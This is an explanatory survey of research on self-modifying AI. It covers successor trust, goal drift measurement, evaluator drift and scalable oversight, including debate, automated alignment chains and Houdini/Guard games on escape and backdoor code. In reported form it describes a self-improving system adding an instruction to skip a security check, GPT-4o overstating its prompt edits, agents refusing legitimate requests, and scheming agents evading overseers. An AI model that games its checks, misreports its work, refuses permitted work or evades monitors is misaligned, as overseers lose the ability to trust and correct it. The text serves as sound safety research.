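An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If *T*₀ is the basic system and *T*₁ adds an axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true, an agent using *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*₀. Adding the same kind of axiom for *T*₁ gives *T*₂, and so on. If the city's first version uses *T*₇, the second can use *T*₆, and the eighth is down to *T*₀. The eighth version can't approve a ninth that reasons as well as it does. Each generation has to accept fewer mathematical truths than the last, even though it was supposed to be more capable.

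An agent using this method can't approve even an exact copy of itself. This is a worse obstacle than the familiar one that some safe designs have no proof of safety, because an agent could avoid that problem by choosing among designs that have a proof. The copy isn't necessarily dangerous, but the agent can't use this method to justify trusting it.

### Partial remedies

Starting with a very tall tower of systems postpones the problem, but trust still runs out after a fixed number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

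In a 2015 paper on Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about one's smarter successors, Benja Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this line of work. They noted that trusting a successor too much can be as bad as trusting it too little. For example, suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, with no deadline. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor, which can leave it to the next one for the same reason. If every agent does this, the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares kept formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning, but doubted that real agents would rely on it entirely.

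Another approach gives up certainty. Logical induction, a 2016 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it reasons further. A logical inductor can come to have roughly the kind of trust in its own future beliefs that the proof-based agent couldn't. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how wrong it may be before then, and it needs far too much computation for practical use. It is also a theory of what to believe, so it doesn't settle what a self-modifying agent should do.

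Demski and colleagues follow up on Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that some expected-utility maximisers would not strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume a "fair" world, in which results depend only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. No proof could succeed without an assumption of this kind, because an environment could give agents worse results for staying the same.

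Demski and colleagues' simplest proof covers an agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation. They find this unsatisfying because no powerful agent could decide everything in advance, and because an agent that makes only one calculation never has to trust the result of another. An agent that decides one case at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although it would do better by modifying itself to always press green. The proof for this kind of agent has to assume that such coordination failures never arise. Demski and colleagues call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption",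 since it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

### Selection among systems that keep their goals

All these results are about a single agent and its successors. Even if every agent kept its goal perfectly, the mix of goals in the world could change, because some systems get copied more than others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this with methods from evolutionary biology.

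In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI instances that share an inherited policy, such as copies of one company's models. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either spends all its resources on making more copies or gives up a fraction *c* of those resources to serve people. Lo and Zhao call the second action "aligned", so the word describes an instance's conduct, not its goals. The inherited policy fixes how often a lineage's instances take this action.

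Suppose two lineages start at the same size and people support both equally. One always serves people, which leaves it 10% smaller after each normal cycle than it would otherwise be, and the other never does. After 50 normal cycles, the helpful lineage is 0.9⁵⁰ times the size of the other and makes up about 0.5% of the population, even though no system has changed its policy. The helpful lineage may have made people better off, and they may have more to spend on AI as a result, but its rival shares that benefit without the 10% loss.

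Helping can survive if people favour the systems that help them. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in shared infrastructure, hits every instance of a lineage at once, and people repair some of them. If people direct repairs towards helpful instances, helping works like insurance. When they offer repairs but no other reward, selection favours the following share of aligned actions, cut off at 0 and 1:

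share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each cycle. People repair a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage's own capacity for repair is *a*, and people's is *h*. With *p* at 2%, *c* at 10%, perfect targeting and no self-repair, the share is 20%. It falls to about 10% if the lineage can do a tenth as much repair as people can, and to zero at roughly a fifth. With no self-repair, the share is zero unless *s* is above about 86%.

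Lo and Zhao find several ways helpful behaviour can disappear. A lineage may do better by putting resources into its own repair than by earning repair from people. If the AI population grows while people's capacity for repair stays fixed, each system may get too little. People may also stop checking which systems help them, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Restrictions on unhelpful systems can keep helpful behaviour common, but once people lift the restrictions, that behaviour erodes unless something else rewards it. Strict penalties combined with poor checks may favour systems that only appear to comply.

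The results depend on these assumptions:

- Policies pass unchanged from one cycle to the next.
- Serving people always costs an instance some reproduction.
- Shocks are random, and each one strikes all instances.
- Instances in a lineage choose independently, and lineages are large enough for chance differences between instances to average out.

The fourth is doubtful for copies of one model, which have the same weights and may well all act alike. A lineage then gets no benefit from mixing helpful and selfish actions, so selection would usually favour one or the other. The second leaves out systems for which helping people is the most profitable option. Lo and Zhao allow for rewards in normal cycles, and selection favours full alignment if the rewards are large enough. With *c* at 10% and people identifying helpful instances 90% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal yield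 is enough. Paying customers may well provide more than that today. Their model isn't based on data about how AI systems spread, so it shows what could cause helpful behaviour to decline but doesn't forecast that it will.

### What an assessor can say about trained networks

Trained neural networks don't exactly meet the conditions of any of these theorems. They have no readable utility function, they make mistakes, and they act without formal proofs. Much of the change in them comes from developers retraining them. Sometimes a system edits its own prompts, memories and tools, perhaps without understanding what the edit will do later. Pu and colleagues describe a system whose improvement procedure, after training on a contaminated benchmark, added an instruction to skip a security check. The system's successors inherited that instruction. That system is closer to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant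 agent than to their realistic one.

An assessor therefore can't rely on goal preservation to keep a good goal in place. Even a network that would refuse to change its own goal might lose it in the next round of training. A proposal that depends on the AI protecting its own values has to explain how the AI predicts the effects of a change, why it judges them by its present values, and what happens when it gets either slightly wrong.

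A bad goal calls for more caution, because a network could resist correction without being a perfect optimiser. It would need only a fairly stable aim, some understanding that retraining would change that aim, and a way to interfere with the retraining. An assessor should check each new version for these, because all three may become more likely as systems grow more capable.

Networks don't need proofs to build successors, so the Löbian obstacle won't stop them. It matters when a proposal promises that the AI will accept only modifications it can prove safe. The proposal then has to specify which formal system each successor will use and how the current version can trust it. It also has to define "safe" in that system, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a network with a learned goal.

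The selection argument carries over most easily because it assumes nothing about how the systems reason, only that policies persist and that some systems get copied more than others. To apply it, an assessor has to find out who decides which versions survive, how reliably they can recognise helpful behaviour, and how long the systems will depend on their support.

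## Measuring drift in systems that modify themselves

An assessor can't use theorems about ideal agents to determine whether a trained network will keep its goal, so researchers have started to measure goal drift. Goal drift is the change in what a system pursues from one update or successor to the next.

The results depend on which part of itself a system can change. Yang and colleagues distinguish improving a model, which changes its weights (the numbers learned in training), from improving an agent built around a model, which changes its tools, memory and feedback. Many current systems do not change the weights. SICA, a coding agent that Pu and colleagues discuss, rewrites its own program, prompts and tools. MASS, another system in their survey, also retrains its model.

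Editing a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the model's values look stable after a hundred edits, that may be because the edits never changed whatever produces those values.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier.

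Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then adopted the draft, discarded it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile. An adopted prompt became the starting point for the next round. In a third of the runs the model had no assigned goal, in another third it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, however it interpreted that. There were 54 runs, three for each combination. Stroganov capped them at 20 rounds, except for one GPT-4o run that he extended to 101.

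Whether a model stopped by itself depended mostly on the model. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within a few rounds, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine. Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts and GPT-4o less than 4%. The instructions also made a difference, as models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs with no assigned goal but in only 7 of the 18 where they were told to improve themselves. A proposal that lets the system decide when it is good enough therefore needs testing with the model and instructions it will actually use.

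Stroganov then looked at which values the prompts expressed. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in most runs of every model. They were present from the first adopted prompt, and GPT-4o's prompts still expressed them after 100 rounds. No model wrote a value into its prompt that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

The wording was less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped every word for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier prompt had contained. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness, but Sonnet's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version. Whether a word survives in the prompt is therefore weak evidence of whether the value does.

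Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them modify anything. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The stable values therefore probably came from the original training, which nothing in the experiment could alter.

### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov also tested whether the changes had made the models better. He took a sample of changes from the runs where the model had to improve itself, along with questions the model had used in its own tests. For each question he generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. He had a judge pick the better answer without telling it which prompt had produced which, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the judge chose a different answer the second time, Stroganov counted the two as indistinguishable.

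| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its changes as major advances. It claimed its fiftieth prompt improved "empathy, cultural insight, and ethical innovation", but it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the older version's shorter, more focused answers. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt. They made only three later changes in total, and the six comparisons for those split evenly among better, worse and indistinguishable.

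In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never mentioned that an apparent difference between two versions might be due to chance. They usually relied on a single conversation per test.

The judge was the same model that had made the change, running under its old prompt, which makes the GPT-4o result ambiguous. GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, which could mean that the answers were equally good or that GPT-4o tends to pick whichever answer is in a particular position. For GPT-5.1, a fair coin would split 11 decisions at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time, so the data don't establish that self-modification made it worse. They do show that a model's confidence in a change is poor evidence that the change helped.

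### The Goal Drift Index

Counting value words in a prompt misses changes in what the model produces. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured changes in a model's answers with a Goal Drift Index. The index compares the current answer to a task with the first one, using four components:

- **Meaning.** Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text means. If θ is the angle between the two embeddings, the drift is (1 − cos θ)/2.
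- **Distribution.** This is the distance between recent answers as a group and the early ones, again using embeddings.
- **Structure.** This is the average relative change in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks, with each feature capped at 1.
- **Vocabulary.** This measures how much the frequencies of words differ.

The index is a weighted sum of the four:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

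An answer with drifts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on these components scores 0.316. Sahoo and colleagues set the danger threshold at 0.44. They chose the weights and the threshold to match people's judgements of whether each answer in a small set had drifted.

Evaluators measure drift from the first version because small changes between neighbouring versions can add up to a large one. Suppose a city accepts any new version of its traffic software that lengthens the average journey by no more than 2% over the previous version, which is within normal variation. Journeys take 40 minutes at the start. If every version adds the full 2%, the twentieth still passes, but journeys now take 40 × 1.02²⁰ = 59.4 minutes. An engineer who compared each version with the original, and allowed 10% in total, would have rejected the fifth.

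With embeddings, even the sum of the steps may understate the total drift. If each new version turns the embedding by 10° in the same direction, the measured drift in meaning is about 0.008 per step, and nine steps add up to only 0.07. But the first and tenth answers are 90° apart, so comparing them directly gives 0.5.

### What the index found

Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 tasks each in coding, school mathematics and truthfulness. The model received feedback on its last answer and tried again, for up to 20 cycles, with only its prompt changing between cycles.

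Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, with average drift of 0.320 and 0.330. Truthfulness improved only from 0.678 to 0.704 and had the highest drift, 0.354. Sahoo and colleagues also set constraints that every answer had to satisfy. The model broke none in coding or mathematics but committed 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. Feedback that makes an answer more fluent may also make it easier to state something false.

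Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system with safeguards can improve itself without losing its alignment. But they did not test the system without the safeguards, and say only that drift would probably have been higher. They also stopped a run once its drift passed the threshold, which helps keep the averages below it. Some of their figures conflict, so the exact results need checking before anyone relies on them. They report that 27.5% of tasks reached a stable answer in one place and 91.5% in another, and they give the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18.

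More fundamentally, the index compares texts, not goals. Correcting a wrong answer can change the text as much as making a right one wrong. Rewording can also register as drift even when behaviour stays the same. In Stroganov's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in GPT-4o's prompt were new at each round, but the judge found no reliable difference in the answers.

The index can also miss a fault, which is a more dangerous error. If the traffic software aimed for short queues on camera from the start and kept doing so, the index would show little drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a fault already present in the first version. They also warn that human oversight may fail against a very capable or deceptive system, so they regard the method as necessary but not sufficient.

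### When the evaluator changes too

Comparing versions also requires a fixed standard, and a system that writes its own tests can change the standard along with itself. A survey by Pu and colleagues describes a study by Guo and colleagues in which a system's own tests kept giving good results while its performance on sealed tests fell. Requiring an outside test before accepting a change reduced the losses. In another experiment in the survey, an evaluator and a set of skills developed together. Once the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything.

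An assessor can detect a change of standard by keeping frozen copies of both the systems and their evaluators, then scoring every copy with every evaluator. Suppose the first version scores 70 with the original evaluator and the second scores 80 with a new one. That looks like a gain of ten points. Scoring all the combinations might give this:

| | Original evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
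| First version | 70 | 82 |
| Second version | 68 | 80 |

Both evaluators rate the second version two points lower than the first. The score appeared to rise only because the new evaluator marks more generously. If the evaluators had disagreed about which version was better, the assessor would have needed an independent standard to decide.

Safety can also weaken when the evaluator stays fixed and nothing in the new data looks harmful. According to Pu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B with one pass through harmless data. They tested the models before and after on the same 330 prompts from eleven prohibited categories, and the models complied with more of them after fine-tuning. This shows that inspecting training data for harmful content isn't enough to establish that an update is safe, though results from these old models don't give the size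 of the effect in current ones.

Memory can have similar effects without any change to the weights. Zhao and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o different records of its own past work. Records of harmless tasks it had carried out made it more likely to act unsafely. Records of refusals made it less likely to act unsafely but more likely to refuse legitimate requests. A test that counted only unsafe actions would not have detected the additional refusals.

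### What each kind of claim requires

Pu and colleagues separate three claims that people can easily confuse when they say a system has improved or stayed safe:

| Claim about | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One update | This change improved the system, or kept it safe | Tests before and after, under the same conditions, that don't rely only on a proxy score |
| A line of successors | The benefit or safety property lasts as later versions inherit the change | Evidence that later versions have the change and use it, with the same tests repeated on them |
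| A revised improvement mechanism | The new way of making updates produces better or safer updates than the old way | A controlled comparison of the updates that each mechanism goes on to produce |

Stroganov's blind comparisons provide evidence about single updates, while his counts of value words and the Goal Drift Index track changes across successive versions of a system. Researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed in both experiments, so neither meets Pu and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement or supports claims about what happens when that procedure is itself revised.

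A bad change can also outlast its cause. In the coding system that inherited an instruction to skip a security check, later versions kept writing insecure code even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

### Paired continuations

Pu and colleagues recommend testing a revised improvement mechanism with paired continuations. The assessor makes two identical copies of the system, including its memory and tools. One copy keeps improving with the old mechanism and the other with the new one, and neither may revise its mechanism during the test. Both get the same tasks, permissions and computing budget. The assessor then gives the resulting systems the same tests, which should cover safety and whether people can still intervene, as well as performance.

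Suppose a system's score rose from 50 to 60 in ten rounds under its old mechanism. The system then revised the mechanism and went from 60 to 75 in the next ten. The second gain is 50% larger, but the new mechanism may not explain all of the increase, because the later rounds also started from a more capable system. The assessor therefore takes the copy that scored 60 and runs it for ten rounds with the old mechanism. If it reaches 73, the new mechanism accounts for only two of the five extra points, and the better starting point accounts for the other three.

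The computing time spent finding the new mechanism also counts. If the search took 100 hours and each ten-round continuation takes 20, then one continuation takes 120 hours including the search, and ten average 30 hours each. A fair test of efficiency gives the old mechanism the same total computing time.

Few studies make this comparison. Pu and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues of 114 studies, including 26 that were presented as recursive self-improvement and claimed to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 compared earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with matched budgets. SICA edited itself 15 times, during which its success rate on 50 programming tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Its developers didn't test the edited versions against a fixed improvement procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from SICA becoming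 better at editing itself.

The runs are also too short to rule out rare changes. MASS went through two cycles of training, and Stroganov's 54 runs produced 690 adopted prompts in total. If each adoption had a one-in-a-thousand chance of shifting the goal, there would be about an even chance of seeing no shift in all 690. If a shift had occurred, the value words might not have revealed it, because they record what a model wrote about itself and not what it would do.

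## Projecting human oversight as systems outgrow it

Frozen evaluators and paired continuations help only while someone can tell whether a result is good. Once AI systems do work that people can't judge, developers need another way to check each new version. The plan they discuss most is to have each generation of AI do research on how to align the next one and help assess whether it is safe. People would hand over more of this work as the systems improve.

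Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI and has since moved to Anthropic, described an early version in *Alignment MVP* (2022). An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's MVP is an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. Leike also finds it easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to come up with one. He asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like.

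### From Agent 0 to Agent N+1

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, model the plan as a series of agents. Developers start with Agent 0 and have to establish that it isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming, given all the evidence. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on. Each assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess its successor.

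In the early rounds, agents run experiments and build tests while people choose the research directions and put the evidence together. Later, the agents invent new measures of alignment and write the assessments themselves. By then the human researchers are more like a funding body reading grant reports.

This is Clymer's chain of trustworthy successors with the assessments made explicit. The chain could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case the developers at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

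### How an honest assessment goes wrong

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy, meaning that reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check, since people can recognise a bus in a photo without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

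Alignment research has many such tasks because nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful AI. An engineer faces a small version of this problem when the traffic software has behaved well in a simulation and the engineer must decide whether to let it close real roads.

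Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 78 and miss 22. If training then teaches the agent to stop making the obvious errors, reviewers find 2 and miss 18. The number they find has fallen by 97%, which looks like an improvement, but almost as many errors get through as before.

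Choosing the best of a million ideas, as Leike describes, is the same kind of selection. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a copy of his post on another forum, called this the main problem with outsourcing alignment research, because it favors whatever looks promising to a human reviewer. Gao and colleagues saw such selection lower real quality with far fewer than a million answers to choose from. Human experts may be harder to fool than a small reward model, but nobody has shown that they could safely choose from a million.

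Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why reviewers may miss an AI's errors. An agent can make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may rush. If an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, every later project that optimises for that measure inherits the flaw. Some correct solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow, so reviewers couldn't recognise an incorrect solution either.

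The mistaken belief in the aether did little harm before experiments led physicists to give it up. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned agent and suffer the consequences before they find the error. This concern is greatest for the later agents. Developers can learn from an error about an agent too weak to do serious harm, though the lesson may not carry over to stronger ones.

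### The arithmetic of a chain

The plan works only if every assessment in the chain is right. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 90%.

| Chance that one assessment is right | Five in a row | Ten in a row | Twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
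| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Suppose instead that all ten assessments rely on one method, such as searching a model's activations for signs of deception, and that the only thing that can go wrong is a 5% chance that the method doesn't work on this kind of agent. The chance that all ten assessments are right is then 95%, compared with 60% when the errors are independent. But a shared flaw makes failure harder to notice, even when it doesn't make failure more likely. With independent errors, the team may discover a mistake about Agent 3 while assessing Agent 4. If the method is at fault, every agent can pass, so nine passes in a row are very little evidence that it works, and repeating it more carefully doesn't help.

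The flaw may also appear partway through the sequence, as when a method works on the first six agents but fails on the seventh because that agent has learned to influence its own training. All research that assumed no agent could do this would then fail together.

Shared flaws do more damage within a single assessment, where people combine many pieces of evidence about the same agent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper would miss a scheming agent half the time and always clear an honest one. If the papers are independent and all ten clear the agent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong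 theory makes every paper clear the agent, the chance is still 2.46%, or about 1 in 41. Another ninety papers built on the same theory would reduce it only to 2.44%.

### How similar AI judges are

Using several AI systems as judges would help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent human experts would probably exceed 33% too. More worryingly, pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also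 found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unexpected event counts as an error for everyone who failed to predict it. Even good forecasters who worked separately would have correlated errors on this measure.

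Correlation limits how much a team gains from adding more judges. If *N* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of one small model answering two-choice questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and unlimited copies would be worth only 1.43 (1/0.70). Mixing different families of models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten models worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Preference training caused much of the correlation. In one model with eight billion parameters, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. This standard way to make models behave better may therefore also make them worse at checking one another.

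Kim and colleagues also used each judge model's own answers to mark other models' work. The judges overrated weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. In the plan, Agent N judges the stronger Agent N+1. If developers trained Agent N+1 on such verdicts, they would teach it to repeat Agent N's mistakes.

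### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, with AI help, judge work they could not judge alone. Many of them are based on the idea that a judge that hears arguments might do better than one that only compares answers.

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides between them. Suppose one AI claims a city's new toll software is safe, and its opponent says the software will delay ambulances. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it depends on something the judge can check without reading the whole program, such as whether one line of code exempts emergency vehicles. If a debater lies, its opponent can easily attack the lie.

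In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI helpers on tasks they can judge directly, such as checking a calculation or summarising a document. They use these helpers to judge harder work, and train a more capable AI on the resulting judgements. That AI can then help them judge even harder work.

Bowkis and colleagues think both methods may fail for safety assessments. Splitting up an assessment still leaves some fuzzy questions, such as how much we can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Current methods assume that one person can answer each of these correctly. Combining the answers is also difficult. A debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, which a single false step can refute. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence with related errors, so the overall conclusion can be overconfident even if every piece is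 sound. Splitting the work is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that such methods can extend human oversight very far. He imagines a huge team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. He thinks they would probably fail even if AIs divided up the job and debated the important points for them. But he notes that the plan only requires people to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

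### Success rates across a capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard" overseeing it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess, on a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten out of eleven votes between them.

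Each model also got separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how much skill in each role rises with general ability. They used these to estimate the success rate when the target system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

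| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

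Debate looks much the best partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges, while more capable judges were better at finding the truth. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the auditors, because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, although they were no better at hiding them.

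These estimates already allow for dividing the gap into smaller steps, with each overseen model becoming the next overseer. Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance to fail. Suppose that in some game a Guard is 400 points better than a Houdini of the same general ability, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the Guard must cross a 400-point gap in one step, its chance of winning is 50%. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 76% chance of winning each step and a 58% chance of winning both. With four steps of 100 points, the chance of winning all four is 52%. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, the chance of success is 9% with one step and 6% with two. A chain of small steps, as Clymer proposes, therefore works best when checking is easier than deceiving, and may do harm when it isn't.

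Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the probabilities instead of running the whole chain, which assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the next. They also told the Houdinis to deceive, so the results don't show how often a model would try to deceive without being told to. The games are simple, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real oversight, but the method could give better ones if researchers applied it to more realistic tasks.

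### Later results on debate

Experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) help explain when debate works. One model proposed answers to coding and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, debate improved on a judge who heard from only one side. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic joined in. A single critique without rebuttals gave most of the benefit.

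Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step and gave the judge the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. Cooperation also removes the opponent who is supposed to expose a lie, so an assessor should be cautious about relying on it when the two models share a mistake or an aim.

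Whether the judge is a person also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, all on judgements about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements. Its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy, with no comparable gain in most settings. Developers who replace human judges with an earlier AI to save time may therefore lose the benefit that made debate attractive.

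All these experiments used questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting closer to the real problem with tasks that only experts can judge. Researchers would give non-experts AI help and compare their verdicts with the experts'. In another proposed test, one team would use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, also with AI help, would try to find them.

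### The case for the plan

Supporters accept many of these problems but think that doing without AI help would be worse. Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up AI development while only people work on safety, the people will probably run out of time unless developers slow down a great deal or the safety problem needs little work. He also argues that if people could build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could also build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best experts. This shows that the plan is at least as feasible as building the superintelligence directly, but both may be infeasible.

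Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because a superintelligence could have invented it. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence of how well it will do on level 3. This evidence is good only if the AI isn't scheming, since a schemer could behave differently once nobody could check its work.

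He is most hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics, and less hopeful about conceptual work, which they can check only by thinking about it. Developers would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve their methods for checking the rest. The two kinds of work may be hard to separate in practice. A reader of Leike's January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* objected that even writing research code involves dozens of fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report.

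In that post, Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves, rather than align superintelligence directly. They should be able to understand the model's work, because alignment research is their own field. As evidence of progress, he cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades what happens. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out much better aligned than the models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 came out better still.

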